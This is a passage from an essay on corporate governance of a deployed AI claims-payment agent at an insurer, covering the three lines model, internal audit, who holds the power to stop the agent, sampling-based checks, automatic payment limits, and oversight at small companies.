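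Critics cited in the paper also point out that the second line may see only what the first chooses to show it, and that people who work close to profit-seekers may come to share their appetite for risk.

A few months later, *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) concentrated on the third line. Directors work part-time and depend on what executives tell them. A CRO can tell the board how large a risk is, and the head of internal audit can tell it how far to trust the CRO's figures. For instance, the people who test a model often built it, and they may play down a worrying result because they want to launch. Auditors could challenge that reading, and staff could take concerns to them without going through management. Schuett acknowledged that audits slow people down, that senior managers can find informal ways to influence auditors, and that few people know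 both auditing and AI.

Both papers are mainly about developers. A deployer such as the insurer has no model tests to audit, but its directors depend on executives as much as a developer's directors do.

Gomez and colleagues compared three things that auditors could examine: the model, the technical systems around it, and its governance (committees, approvals and lines of responsibility). Governance audits are the cheapest and least disruptive, since auditors can mostly rely on interviews and documents, but they can miss what happens in practice. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit bureau Equifax had risk registers and written incident procedures, but staff had left known software flaws unpatched. An insurer with a small audit budget will be tempted to buy a governance audit, from which it would learn the least about wrong payments.

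Consultants at three firms, all of which sell advice on AI oversight, disagree about whether one person should be in charge overall. Minard and Mellendorf (2026), in *Deconstructing the Myth of the AI Risk Owner*, written for Crowe, argue against assigning AI risk to a single owner. They would make business units responsible for performance, technology teams for monitoring, and compliance for legal requirements, and would name people who can stop a system under conditions set in advance. Deloitte similarly recommends mapping who can approve, pause or restrict each system, but wants one person accountable for each use of AI. Accenture's Ryan Whelan, interviewed by Alspach (2026) in *Every Company Now Needs An AI Risk Officer*, called instead for one fully empowered executive. Whelan works on cyber risk, where a quick decision by one person may matter more than knowledge of claims.

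### One arrangement for a deployer

The insurer could have engineers and adjusters monitor the agent, since they have the access and skill to do it. It could give the power to stop the agent to a separate group that doesn't profit from it, and have auditors sample the agent's payments.

The engineers would run the monitor, keep payment records that the agent can't alter, and test each new version on settled claims before it goes live. Adjusters would check 60 of the monitor's alerts each month and 50 random payments each week. They would report how many errors they found and how many cases they checked.

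Two people in the risk department, with deputies for holidays, would have the power to stop the agent. Their pay wouldn't depend on how many claims the agent handles. They would have their own access to the payment records, so they wouldn't have to rely on what the claims department shows them. They could lower the payment limit, send one type of claim back to adjusters or switch the agent off. Security's on-call staff could carry out their orders at night.

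A rule set in advance would spare this group some arguments. For example, the payment limit could fall automatically if adjusters find nine or more real errors among the 60 alerts, unless the group cancels the change in writing. At JPMorgan, by contrast, someone had to act to enforce a limit. With the monitor described earlier, chance alone would trigger the rule in about 3% of ordinary months, or roughly once every two and a half years. If the error rate tripled, the rule would trigger in the first month about 85% of the time.

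The rule fails if the monitor can't recognize the new errors, so the auditors would begin with the payments and leave the policies for later. Every three months, they could pay an outside adjuster to review 100 payments from the bank's records and 100 alerts that staff had dismissed. That is too few to find rare errors, but enough to show whether staff are dismissing real errors or skipping their checks. They could also run the test with the extra dollar.

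The adjusters' part would take about 46 hours a month at ten minutes per case, or a little over a quarter of one person's time. The auditors' sample would take about 33 hours a quarter. The engineers would cost more, perhaps one full-time salary. Each false alarm would also make customers wait while adjusters handled claims the agent could have paid correctly. The arrangement would make little sense for a chatbot that suggests titles for internal memos.

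Its weakness is that dividing duties can leave nobody responsible. Schuett quotes a common criticism of the three lines model: "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". The engineers may assume the risk department is watching the totals, while the risk department assumes the engineers would call if something were wrong. In a webinar that Minard and Mellendorf describe, someone from a financial firm said, "We have an AI committee, but no one wants to sign off on risk." The VA had also divided the work. Its AI teams knew about the tools and its patient safety centre knew about the harm, but neither could connect the two.

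One remedy is to make the head of claims answer for the total number of wrong payments, however many other people are involved. Kalev and colleagues' results give some support to assigning responsibility this clearly. The head of claims would then also need the power to lower the limit, because authority has to match accountability, as experts told TechTarget about CISOs. The risk department could stop the agent over the head of claims' objection, but the head of claims could tighten restrictions on the agent without the department's permission.

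A second remedy is to give every handover a deadline. If the risk department hasn't answered a warning within one working day, the limit falls. This requires almost no extra resources, and it makes failing to answer a decision that someone will have to explain.

### Whether placement matters

The focus on departments may be misplaced. A compliance team with good data, a proper budget and the power to stop the agent would surely do better than a model validation team with none of these. The Federal Reserve comes close to this view in its guidance, writing that the quality of validation depends "on the rigor and effectiveness of the review rather than on organizational structure".

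Much of the evidence supports the objection. The banks that Congress forced to create risk committees and CRO posts didn't become measurably safer, while Ellul and Yerramilli found lower risk at banks whose risk departments had more standing. The arguments about whether a chief compliance officer should report to the general counsel rest mainly on surveys of job satisfaction. The VA's first response left both AI teams where they were and gave the patient safety centre a seat at a meeting. If that works, it will also support the objection, because the VA will have added a connection without moving either team.

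The main evidence on the other side comes from a study of up to 372 US banks. *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) found that banks whose CRO reported directly to the board did better in the crisis. The reporting line may not have caused the better results, and the study measured results by what shareholders earned, which is a very indirect measure of how many bad decisions the banks made.

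The objection is therefore mostly right about the department's name but less convincing about independence. A company can give any department more money, better data or the right to switch off a system, but the CIO still chose the agent and the head of claims still has a target to meet. Even the Federal Reserve's guidance doesn't treat structure as irrelevant, since it lists "sufficient independence" alongside expertise and influence as a condition for effective challenge.

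Placement also affects who gets the data and the budget. In Deloitte's survey of 662 technology leaders, only 11% considered legal, compliance and risk teams critical to achieving their objectives. A technology department that controls an agent's logs may not think to share them with a risk team unless that team has a right to them.

A company could sensibly start with whatever is hardest to add later. The insurer would struggle to teach its risk department to price a roof repair, and would find it just as hard to make its claims department indifferent to how many claims it closes. It can leave the pricing knowledge in claims and the indifference in risk, and move what transfers easily, such as records and the right to lower a limit.

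### Small companies

A company with 40 employees can't divide oversight among three groups. One person may buy the agent, watch it, decide whether to stop it and write the report for the regulator. Such a company may not even have a CISO, the most common overseer among the smallest companies Hinton describes.

A single overseer who notices a problem can act on it at once, without having to pass a warning to anyone else. Access and authority are easy to provide, but independence is almost impossible because the person who chose the agent also decides whether choosing it was a mistake.

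The company can get some independence by hiring outside auditors. Gomez and colleagues note that an outsourced audit is quick to set up and brings experience from other organizations. Monzo, a British online bank, started with fully outsourced internal audit in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024. But a firm that audits the agent and also sells AI consulting has a financial reason to soften its criticism. A retired adjuster who recalculates payments two days a month might be cheaper and more useful.

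Random checks are less useful when there are few claims. At the large insurer's error rate, a small insurer with 2,000 claims a month would have about one serious error a month, and 50 random checks would find it one month in 40. The small insurer would do better to have a person check the 100 largest payments, which takes about 17 hours, and to set a low limit on what the agent can pay alone. Before the agent goes live, the overseer could also write down how many wrong payments would justify switching it off, and give a copy to the owner or the outside accountant.
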